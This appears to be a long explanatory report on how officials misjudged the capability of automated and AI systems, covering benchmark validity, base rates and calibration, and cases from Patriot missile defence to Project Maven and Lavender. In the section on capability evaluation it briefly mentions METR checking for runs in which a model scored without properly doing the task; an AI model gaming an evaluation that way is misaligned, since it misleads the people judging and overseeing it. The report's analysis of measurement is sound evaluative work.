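# How Officials' Mistaken Beliefs About AI Capability Shaped What Governments Bought and Deployed

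## What counts as a mistaken belief about AI capability?

Governments have paid for machines that take over part of a human judgement since at least the 1950s, when US agencies funded research into automatic translation of Russian. Later they bought software that identifies incoming missiles, formulas that score defendants, programs that flag benefit claims as fraudulent and, in the past few years, chatbots and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The officials behind these purchases had to judge what the machines could do, usually without being able to check for themselves, and some were badly wrong. Some believed a system had abilities it lacked and used it on real people or in a real war, while others turned down or never tried a system that would have worked.

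An overestimate is a belief that a system is more capable than independent measurement shows, and an underestimate is a belief that it is less capable. Most of the difficulty in applying these definitions comes from deciding what "capable" means.

### What "90 percent accurate" leaves out

Suppose a vendor offers a police force a program that reads car number plates and calls it 90 percent accurate. The meaning of that figure depends on what the vendor measured. If the vendor counted single characters, and a plate has seven, the program reads a whole plate correctly only about 48 percent of the time (0.9 to the seventh power, assuming errors on different characters are independent). If the vendor counted whole plates, it may have tested the program on photographs of parked cars at noon, while the police will film moving traffic on wet nights. And if the police want to stop stolen cars, they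 also need a current list of stolen cars. With an outdated list, even a program that never misreads a plate will send officers after a driver who got the car back last month.

Capability therefore means what a system can do on a stated task, under stated conditions, by a stated measure. If any of these changes, "90 percent" becomes a different claim. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly says that accuracy figures should be paired with a test set that represents expected use and with details of the test method. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Wet nights are a distribution shift for the plate reader. A buyer can find out how much the shift matters by running an operational test, with ordinary users under conditions close to real use.

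Much of the evidence about modern AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. NIST's *New Report*, released in February 2026, distinguishes two things that a benchmark percentage can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the questions are only a sample. An official choosing between two products presumably wants the generalized figure, but evaluators don't always make clear which one they have published.

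METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, spells out the terms of its capability claims in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its "50%-time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR also publishes an 80 percent version. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The human experts are skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and that performance drops substantially when evaluators score the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. A minister who hears only that "AI can now do a day's work" does not learn the success rate, the kinds of task tested, who the human experts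 were or how the work was scored.

### Capability, reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a system performs a task across the conditions of real use. Systems with the same average score can differ a lot in reliability. If one system always succeeds at nine of ten tasks and always fails at the tenth, and another has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each task on each attempt, both average 90 percent. Staff can learn not to give the first system the tenth task, but they have to check all of the second system's work because they can't predict which attempts will fail.

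Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran each task several times, computed (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and averaged the results over all tasks. The consistent system above scores 1, the erratic one scores 0.64, and a system that succeeds at every task half the time scores 0. They also measured how well models handle reworded instructions and technical faults, and whether a model's confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, capability rose quickly but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on a simulated customer-service benchmark and almost none on a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two benchmarks are weak evidence of a general trend, but the practical point doesn't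 depend on one. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. An official who correctly believes that an agent succeeds at 90 percent of tasks can therefore still be wrong to deploy it autonomously.

A system can also fail a trial that it could have passed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Bad instructions, missing tools or too little computing time can make a competent system perform badly. METR therefore adjusts a model's tools on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, and checks afterwards that the model had enough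 computing budget. It also looks for runs in which the model scored without properly doing the task, since those would make the estimate too high. A casual trial in a government office probably includes none of these steps, so it can make a system look more or less capable than it is.

Officials can also be mistaken about validity, which is whether the system, or the test of the system, measures the thing that matters. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) distinguishes this from reliability. A reliable test produces consistent outcomes, but it has little use unless it is also valid. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses, from which an examiner infers lying, but fear of the test can produce the same responses in someone who is telling the truth. A risk-assessment tool, which is a formula or model that scores how likely a defendant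 or prisoner is to reoffend or miss court, raises a similar problem because police records contain arrests, while the judge wants to know about crimes.

AI benchmarks have this weakness too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same stated subject often ranked the models differently, especially for safety. One test, BBQ-accuracy, is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings are closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so an official who reads the score as evidence of fairness may be looking at a reasoning score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that about half of the papers discussed validity and nearly all had at least one weakness. The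 review mainly covered leading academic conferences, so its findings may not apply to tests that companies build for themselves.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Many government systems search for something rare, such as fraud, weapons or spies. For these systems, even an honest and valid accuracy figure can mislead.

An agency runs detection software over 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 (1 percent) are fraudulent. The software correctly flags 900 (90 percent) of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 4,950 (5 percent) of the 99,000 honest ones. About 15 percent of the 5,850 flags that staff receive are correct.

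The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a system wrongly flags, which here is 5 percent. The share of flags that are wrong is 85 percent. People easily confuse the two. A caseworker who knows that the software has "5 percent false alarms" may well conclude that a flagged claimant is 95 percent likely to be a fraudster. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The software classified almost 95 percent of the claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would have classified 99 percent correctly.

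What drives the result is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. With the same software and the same 100,000 claims:

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 90 | 4,995 | about 2 percent |
| 1 percent | 900 | 4,950 | about 15 percent |
| 10 percent | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 67 percent |

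Real base rates vary this much inside one agency. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates in DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) that fraud overpayments took 2.2 percent of all benefit spending. For Universal Credit, which supports people on low incomes or out of work, the figure was 6.8 percent. For the State Pension it rounded to 0.0. A detector that earned its reputation on Universal Credit would produce almost nothing but false alarms on pensions. (These are shares of money. Shares of claims can look quite different: the department overpaid 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims, counting honest mistakes and its own errors along with fraud.)

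An agency can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system raises a flag, but the system will then miss more real cases. The National Research Council explains that the number of each kind of error depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph is assumed to be more accurate than the research supports. With a sensitive threshold, the test catches 8 spies, but 1,598 loyal employees also fail, about 200 for each spy caught. With a strict threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly.

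### When confidence is the mistake

A belief is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often such beliefs turn out true. Suppose an official approves 20 systems and is 90 percent sure that each will work, but only 12 (60 percent) do. If the official were well calibrated, about 18 should have worked. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the systems succeed or fail independently, a calibrated official would see 12 or fewer work in only about one in 2,400 such batches. If the official had bought only one system and it failed, that would be weak evidence of miscalibration, since a calibrated official should expect such a failure one time in ten.

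Officials seem to be overconfident in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The questions were about world affairs, not software, and the officials answered with quick intuitions rather than considered judgements. Evidence from real work is more mixed. The same article cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who analysed 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found them underconfident.

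Overconfidence also differs from overestimating a machine. An official who is 90 percent sure that a program cannot do a job, and is wrong as often as the survey suggests, is overconfident but underestimates the program.

### What it takes to show that a belief mattered

Procurement history rarely supplies twenty similar judgements to check together. Officials seldom write down odds, and governments classify many of the judgements that matter most. A disaster alone is therefore weak evidence of a mistaken belief. Measurements over many trials are much stronger evidence. If a commander believed that a sensor would detect 90 percent of targets, and testers later found that it detected 200 out of 500, luck would not explain the gap.

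A case must include a recorded belief about what the system could do, a decision based on that belief, and an independent evaluation of the system. The belief may be recorded in testimony, a contract, a manual or a court judgment, for instance. An evaluation is independent if the body that carried it out neither sells the system nor gains credit from its success. A vendor's own trial doesn't qualify as an independent evaluation, though it may be good evidence of what the buyer believed.

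The decision is usually the hardest part to establish, because officials buy and keep systems for many reasons. A minister may want to look tough on fraud. A department may have to cut staff and take whatever software is available. A commander may know that a weapon is unreliable but judge that having no weapon is worse. An operator may follow a machine without much belief about it, out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. An agency can even have reasons to use a tool it knows is inaccurate, such as the polygraph. The National Research Council judged the polygraph too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, but thought it might deter spies and prompt confessions because the people taking the test believe in it. In the same report, the Council warned of the danger that an agency will come to believe in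 the test too and relax its other precautions.

How officials responded to the measurement can help show whether their earlier belief influenced the decision. If they withdrew or restricted the system, the belief probably did. If they read the results and changed nothing, cost or politics is the better explanation. This check is imperfect because officials also defend past decisions to avoid embarrassment.

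### Which mistakes leave a record

Most of the documented cases are overestimates, at least partly because overestimates are more likely to be discovered. When an agency trusts a system too much, someone may lose their income or go to jail. That person can hire a lawyer, and auditors and journalists may then investigate. Trusting a system too little usually leaves work undone, such as a backlog that doesn't shrink or documents that go unread when software could have translated them, and this harm has no clear date. An agency that never runs the system also never collects the data that would expose the mistake. Underestimates mostly come to light when another office adopts the rejected system and it works, or when events force officials to change their minds suddenly.

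Systems that performed about as well as officials expected are the least documented, because few people investigate a success. A collection of cases can therefore show how mistaken beliefs arise and what they lead to, but not how common they are or whether overestimates are more common than underestimates.

This history includes older automated systems because the buyer's position has changed less than the technology. Officials in 1960 and 2026 alike face a system they can't inspect, figures supplied by its seller, and conditions of use that differ from the demonstration. The base-rate arithmetic is the same for a polygraph, a ten-line formula and a neural network. Older cases also tend to have fuller evidence because their audits and lawsuits are finished.

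Frontier AI differs from a missile-defence computer in ways that matter for the comparison. The computer had one job, while a general-purpose model has thousands, with a different level of capability at each. Models also improve so fast that an official's belief can be accurate when it is formed and wrong by the time the contract is signed. Measurements can fall behind too. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results saying that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

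## Why did the US Army trust the Patriot missile system too much?

The US Army fielded Patriot in the early 1980s to shoot down Soviet aircraft, and later adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials announced near-perfect results that their own records could not support. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews the Army had taught to trust the system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Both overestimates of Patriot are well documented, but it is less clear that the first led to the second.

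### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew works. When the radar detects an object, a computer follows it across successive radar returns and builds a track, a record of its position, speed and direction. The computer compares the track with stored criteria and classifies the object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmitters). The battery also sends a coded radio challenge known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. MIT Technology Review explains that the crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. If the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the crew sees a missile icon.

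*Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army psychologist John Hawley, describes two modes the crew can use. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the decision, but nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few chances to influence the steps before launch.

Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely. Early studies that Hawley took part in suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step,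 so crews switched to automatic in 1991.

### The shrinking success rate of 1991

Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of them, meaning that they launched at least one interceptor at each. Television showed the flashes overhead. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, once put the record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*

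The official overall success rate then fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent that May and 59 percent in April 1992, where it stayed (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, 1999). The Army was rescoring the same battles, partly because Congress had begun to ask how it had scored them.

*Operation Desert Storm* (1992), testimony by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the Patriot project manager's claim of 70 percent success. He relied mainly on two documents. One was a spreadsheet that did not match the records behind it. The other covered only a third of the Saudi engagements and counted a Scud as destroyed by Patriot unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground, so a Scud that landed in empty desert could count as a kill.

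*Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) identifies the same assumption in the assessment that the Army had presented to congressional staff earlier that year. Steven Hildreth, a defence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, noted that the Army once relied on a report of no ground damage although Saudi officers had confirmed damage from the attack. He counted only one claimed warhead kill with credible data at every step of the Army's own method.

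That September GAO published a fuller report, also titled *Operation Desert Storm*. It found strong evidence of a kill in about 9 percent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. In another 16 percent the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close. Together these were the quarter of engagements, about 11, in which the Army had high confidence that it had destroyed or disabled the warhead.

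The 9 percent is the share of engagements with good evidence of success. It is sometimes misread as Patriot's success rate, but some of the other engagements may have been hits that left no trace. The auditors concluded that nobody had the data to determine how well Patriot had done.

### Why the explosions misled people

The interceptor used in 1991 worked by exploding near its target and throwing out metal fragments. If it failed to find a target, it blew itself up after a set delay, so a miss also produced a flash in the sky. On video the fireballs looked 50 to 400 metres across, but the fragments were lethal only within about 5 to 10 metres, so an Iraqi Scud could pass through what looked like the middle of the explosion undamaged. Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, even when nothing had hit them, and a viewer could easily mistake the debris for evidence of a successful interception.

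The crews' screens were not much better evidence. Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could set off the warhead at up to six times the required distance and the system would still record a kill, even though the warhead had little or no chance of destroying anything from that far away.

Recordings of the radar data would have helped in assessing Patriot's performance, but the system had no built-in recorder. Portable recorders existed. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), US commanders decided not to use them because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. Ground searches were also limited. In Saudi Arabia, a single Army engineer investigated about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters.

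Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT used television footage to judge whether Patriot had hit its targets. A Scud moved up to about 70 metres between video frames, so they could not measure near misses exactly, but they could recognise wide ones. They counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the gap between the Patriot's fireball and the Scud was at least three times the distance the Scud moved per frame. Of 32 attempts, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked at what happened next, such as an explosion on the ground. Including engagements with less complete footage, they scored 29 engagements, of which 28 were failures and one was unclear. They found no evidence that Patriot had destroyed any warheads. Israel's wartime defence minister and its chief of staff later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over their country.

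The Army and Raytheon, which makes Patriot, replied that commercial video could not establish whether Patriots had destroyed Scuds. A study the Army commissioned from its White Sands test range reached the same conclusion. Robert Stein, a Raytheon engineer, also published a rebuttal of an earlier article in which Postol had argued from casualties and building damage in Israel. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, argued that at 30 frames a second, a real kill would often look like a miss because the Scud would already have moved past the explosion when the camera recorded it. He added that the flashes on the ground might be from burning fuel or the force of impact, not live warheads.

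Sullivan and colleagues, most of them members of a panel set up by the American Physical Society, reviewed these objections and found them "largely wanting". They agreed that the footage could not give exact distances, but a camera too crude to measure 10 metres can still show a miss of 200 metres. The Patriot's defenders also pointed out that batteries fired about three interceptors at each Scud, so some misses on film would be expected. But where a camera followed the Scud all the way down, it would have recorded any other explosion nearby. The panel did, however, reject the MIT researchers' view that air friction alone made the falling warheads glow.

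The panel could not compare the two sets of scores case by case, because the Army's scores for individual engagements were classified. The video evidence shows that even 59 percent was probably far too high, but it can't establish the correct figure for the whole war.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. GAO could establish the cause in this case because its auditors were able to check the software.

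After Patriot first detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it will appear next and examines only that part of the sky. The prediction depends on the target's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer then had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 bits of it. The loss was about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, which brings the error to about 0.34 seconds. GAO's figures show how the search area drifted:

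| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The same GAO report also gives a speed of 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,700 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The battery would have lost the Scud at either speed, because Patriot loses a Scud once the search area has shifted by half its width. That happens after about 20 hours, and this battery had been running for more than 100.

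The Army had a warning from Israel, whose commanders did use recorders. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but the officials did not use the data to work out when the system would stop being effective. They believed that the Israeli case was unusual and that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not specify a number of hours. They presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for the problem to matter. Crews could have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds by switching the system off and on again.

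The Army was mistaken more about how soldiers would use Patriot than about its software. It had designed the system to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, so the small error had been harmless. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed put and ran for days. This was a distribution shift, and an operational test of ordinary length would probably have missed the problem.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reported from Army documents that it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but did not reach the battery until after the attack. Both dates can be right, since the tape still had to travel within the country.

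### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired. The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second kind of IFF, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's ordinary descent fit them.

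The board also blamed the Army's training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. It estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) put the decision time at less than ten seconds.

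After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers onto standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. With no real missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

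The Army's first history of the campaign was triumphant. Patriot had hit all nine of the Iraqi missiles it engaged, and a colonel wrote that critics of its lethality "should be forever silenced", according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Iraq had fired at least 23 missiles, and the Army did not officially explain why Patriot had not engaged nine of the others.

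The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, accepted most of the good news. It judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and called the missile defence a substantial success. So Patriot's capability against ballistic missiles was real this time, at least against slower missiles that did not break up in flight. The shootings, the Board concluded, came from three weaknesses:

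- IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Air-defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- Patriot worked largely automatically, with operators trained to trust its software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks.

There was no heavy missile attack. Patriot units had nine missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the Board estimated that units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Two wrongful shootings in millions of chances is a minute false alarm rate, but two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. An officer could have been right that Patriot hardly ever mistakes an aircraft for a missile and still have been wrong to let it fire unchecked, because real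 missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft.

Hawley, whom a general asked in 2004 to explain the shootings, was more critical of the Army. He found that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and operators were not taught about it in training. The Army assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could. Its own board of inquiry criticised their training as "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley put little of the blame on the operators, who in his view had done what the Army taught them to do. He argues that a system is fully automatic in practice if its operator lacks the training to overrule it.

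### Did the Navy do better with Aegis?

The Army modelled part of its remedy on the Navy's Aegis, the air-defence system on US cruisers and destroyers. Aegis crews also have very little time to tell aircraft from missiles, but in a ship's combat information centre they have more people and information to draw on than the two soldiers in a Patriot control station. The Army planned a similar centre for its Patriot battalions, though the plan was not evidence that such a centre would work for Patriot. In the operational test that followed, wrongful shootings like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, partly because the Army had again trained the crews badly.

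On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an F-14 fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. Officers remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship, but the radar data recorded by Aegis showed it climbing. One operator had pressed the wrong button 23 times. Patriot crews in 2003 believed false information from their system, whereas the Vincennes crew misread correct data, so keeping people in control does not always prevent mistaken shootdowns. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both cases to the way the armed forces acquire and develop software, rather than to the crews.

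More recently, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Both of the jet's crew survived. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of backup aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group of ships. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the data link and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks and that the group had done little about it. The Defense Science Board had complained of much the same problems twenty years earlier.

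Aegis's clearest advantage over Patriot in these cases was its data recorder. Investigators of the Vincennes incident could check the crew's memories against the recorded data. With Patriot, the Army was still arguing a year after the war about how well the system had worked against Scuds.

### How far does 1991 explain 2003?

Hawley thinks the connection is strong. In his account, the Army came out of the Gulf War confident in Patriot, grew complacent and relied on the automatic mode without good reason. He warned developers and trainers about this in 1992, without effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. After the shootings, an investigator who read Hawley's old paper told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

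The British board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all found that the Army trained crews to trust the system, so that finding is well supported. Of the three, only Hawley traces the trust to Patriot's apparent success in 1991. He knew the Patriot community well, but he was explaining events that had proved him right, and he drew partly on classified inquiry reports that outsiders cannot check.

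The Gulf War changed Patriot's role as well as its reputation. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The Army might have chosen this focus even if it had known how badly Patriot performed in 1991, because ballistic missiles were a real threat and few other weapons could stop them.

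Excessive trust explains the Tornado shooting better than the F/A-18 shooting. A more sceptical Patriot crew might have waited before firing on the Tornado, although a working IFF would also have saved the aircraft. By the time the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders trusted Patriot so little that they had put the launchers on standby. The officer who gave the fatal order did not mean to fire, because he had forgotten, or never knew, what the automatic mode would do.

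Later events are another reason for caution. Hawley thinks the most important change since 2003 is that the Army now accepts that Patriot is not always right. Instructors now teach crews how to question its classifications. Yet in 2017 he reported that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that crews still made the same kinds of error in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

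## How accurate did armed forces think their targeting software was?

Patriot classifies targets by criteria that people chose. Over the past decade, armed forces have added software that learns its criteria from examples, such as drone images in which analysts have marked every vehicle. It is hard to tell which criteria the software has learned, so its users depend heavily on measurements of how often it is right. Armed forces publish few of these measurements, and many of the public ones come from what officers told reporters.

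### Ninety percent confident, 25 percent right

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program that labelled targets in sensor data. Its training data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then tested it on data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson found the confidence more worrying than the errors.

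Engineers would expect a distribution shift to cause this drop in accuracy. A program that has learned to identify a missile by the long outline it has from the side has little information to use when the camera is overhead, but the unchanged confidence needs more explanation.

A typical recogniser gives each possible label a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two labels, "missile" and "not a missile", raw scores of 2.2 and 0 become about 90 and 10 percent (the first is e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + 1)). Engineers train the program by adjusting it until it gives high percentages to the correct labels on a set of training images. This doesn't train it to give lower percentages when an image is unlike any in that set, and the percentages must still add up to 100 even if the image shows something that never appeared in training.

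A program's confidence can therefore be miscalibrated, just as an official's can. If fewer than 90 percent of the answers it gave at 90 percent confidence were right, engineers can rescale the percentages, but the correction holds only for images like the ones they checked. In Simpson's test, an officer who tried to be cautious by acting only on detections above 90 percent confidence could still have accepted three wrong detections for every right one.

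Simpson gave round numbers from one test and did not say how many images it included. The Air Force found the problem in an experiment, before anyone used the program in combat, so nobody acted on a mistaken belief. But an officer who had seen only the oblique images would have had good reason to overestimate the program.

Simpson blamed the training data, which is hard to improve. The Air Force can't film Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, as carmakers can with pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images made from real ones, which presumably help most with the variations the developers anticipated.

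### What Maven's 60 percent leaves out

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and objects in drone video, because it had far more video than analysts could watch. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reported that a week into its first combat trials, Maven identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still citing these numbers in March 2026, and the Pentagon does not seem to have released newer ones.

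Maven didn't necessarily get worse when its score fell from 80 to 60 percent, since the tests may have used different objects, sensors or scoring. It's also unclear whether the 60 percent figure counts missed objects, false detections or both. This matters because labelling a school bus as a tank could get people killed, while missing a tank leaves the analyst no worse off than before. There is no published figure for analysts in bad weather, though they presumably do worse than 84 percent too.

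These figures don't show that the Pentagon overestimated Maven, because they came from the Pentagon, and its policy still required people to select every target. Software that recognises objects less accurately than an analyst can still be worth having. Suppose drones film 1,000 tanks, but analysts only have time to watch a tenth of the footage, which shows 100 of them. If the analysts spot 84 percent of those, they find 84. Software that spots 60 percent but covers all the footage finds 600, and the analysts can spend their time checking its detections instead. If it also produces 20,000 false detections, though, they may be no better off. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, seems to have used Maven in roughly this way. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, the command's chief technology officer said after strikes on more than 85 targets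 in Iraq and Syria in February 2024 that computer vision had helped to identify where threats might be.

Some sellers of similar software are also cautious about it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the news site Military Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company the reporter spoke to left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

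By 2026 Maven had become a much larger product. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines drone and satellite images with radar and intercepted communications, and it proposes weapons and plans of attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system gained Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, in late 2024. Commanders can use the combination to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. The 60 percent figure covers only object recognition, in 2024 or earlier, so it cannot be used to judge the quality of these rankings.

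The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Officials mostly praised the system's speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds. The Pentagon's chief AI officer called it "revolutionary" that one system could take a commander from finding a target to attacking it. Neither gave an error rate in these remarks. In March, the deputy secretary of defence made Maven a permanent programme and told all the services to adopt it by September. The only public accuracy figures for Maven were then two years old and covered one component, though the Pentagon may hold better figures in secret.

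### Lavender and the 3,700 wrong names

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, describes software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. Because of this result, they said, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. In the first weeks of the war, +972 Magazine reported, the software marked as many as 37,000 people.

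This check was a better measurement than many. The staff sampled at random from the people Lavender had flagged, so the 10 percent is the share of flags that were wrong. Commanders need that number, and agencies often don't have it. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of three or four percentage points, so the true number could have been between about 2,500 and 5,000.

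The false alarm rate would still have been tiny. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 wrong names would mean Lavender wrongly marked fewer than one in 500 of the people who were not militants. Someone told only this rate might think the system was close to perfect.

There are reasons to doubt the 90 percent figure. Most of Gaza's people fled their homes during the war, so software trained on their peacetime habits would then have faced unfamiliar data. If the army lowered the score needed to put someone on the list, the share of wrong names would have risen. Another problem is that the check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is not the same as fighting for it, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. Lavender reportedly sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants.

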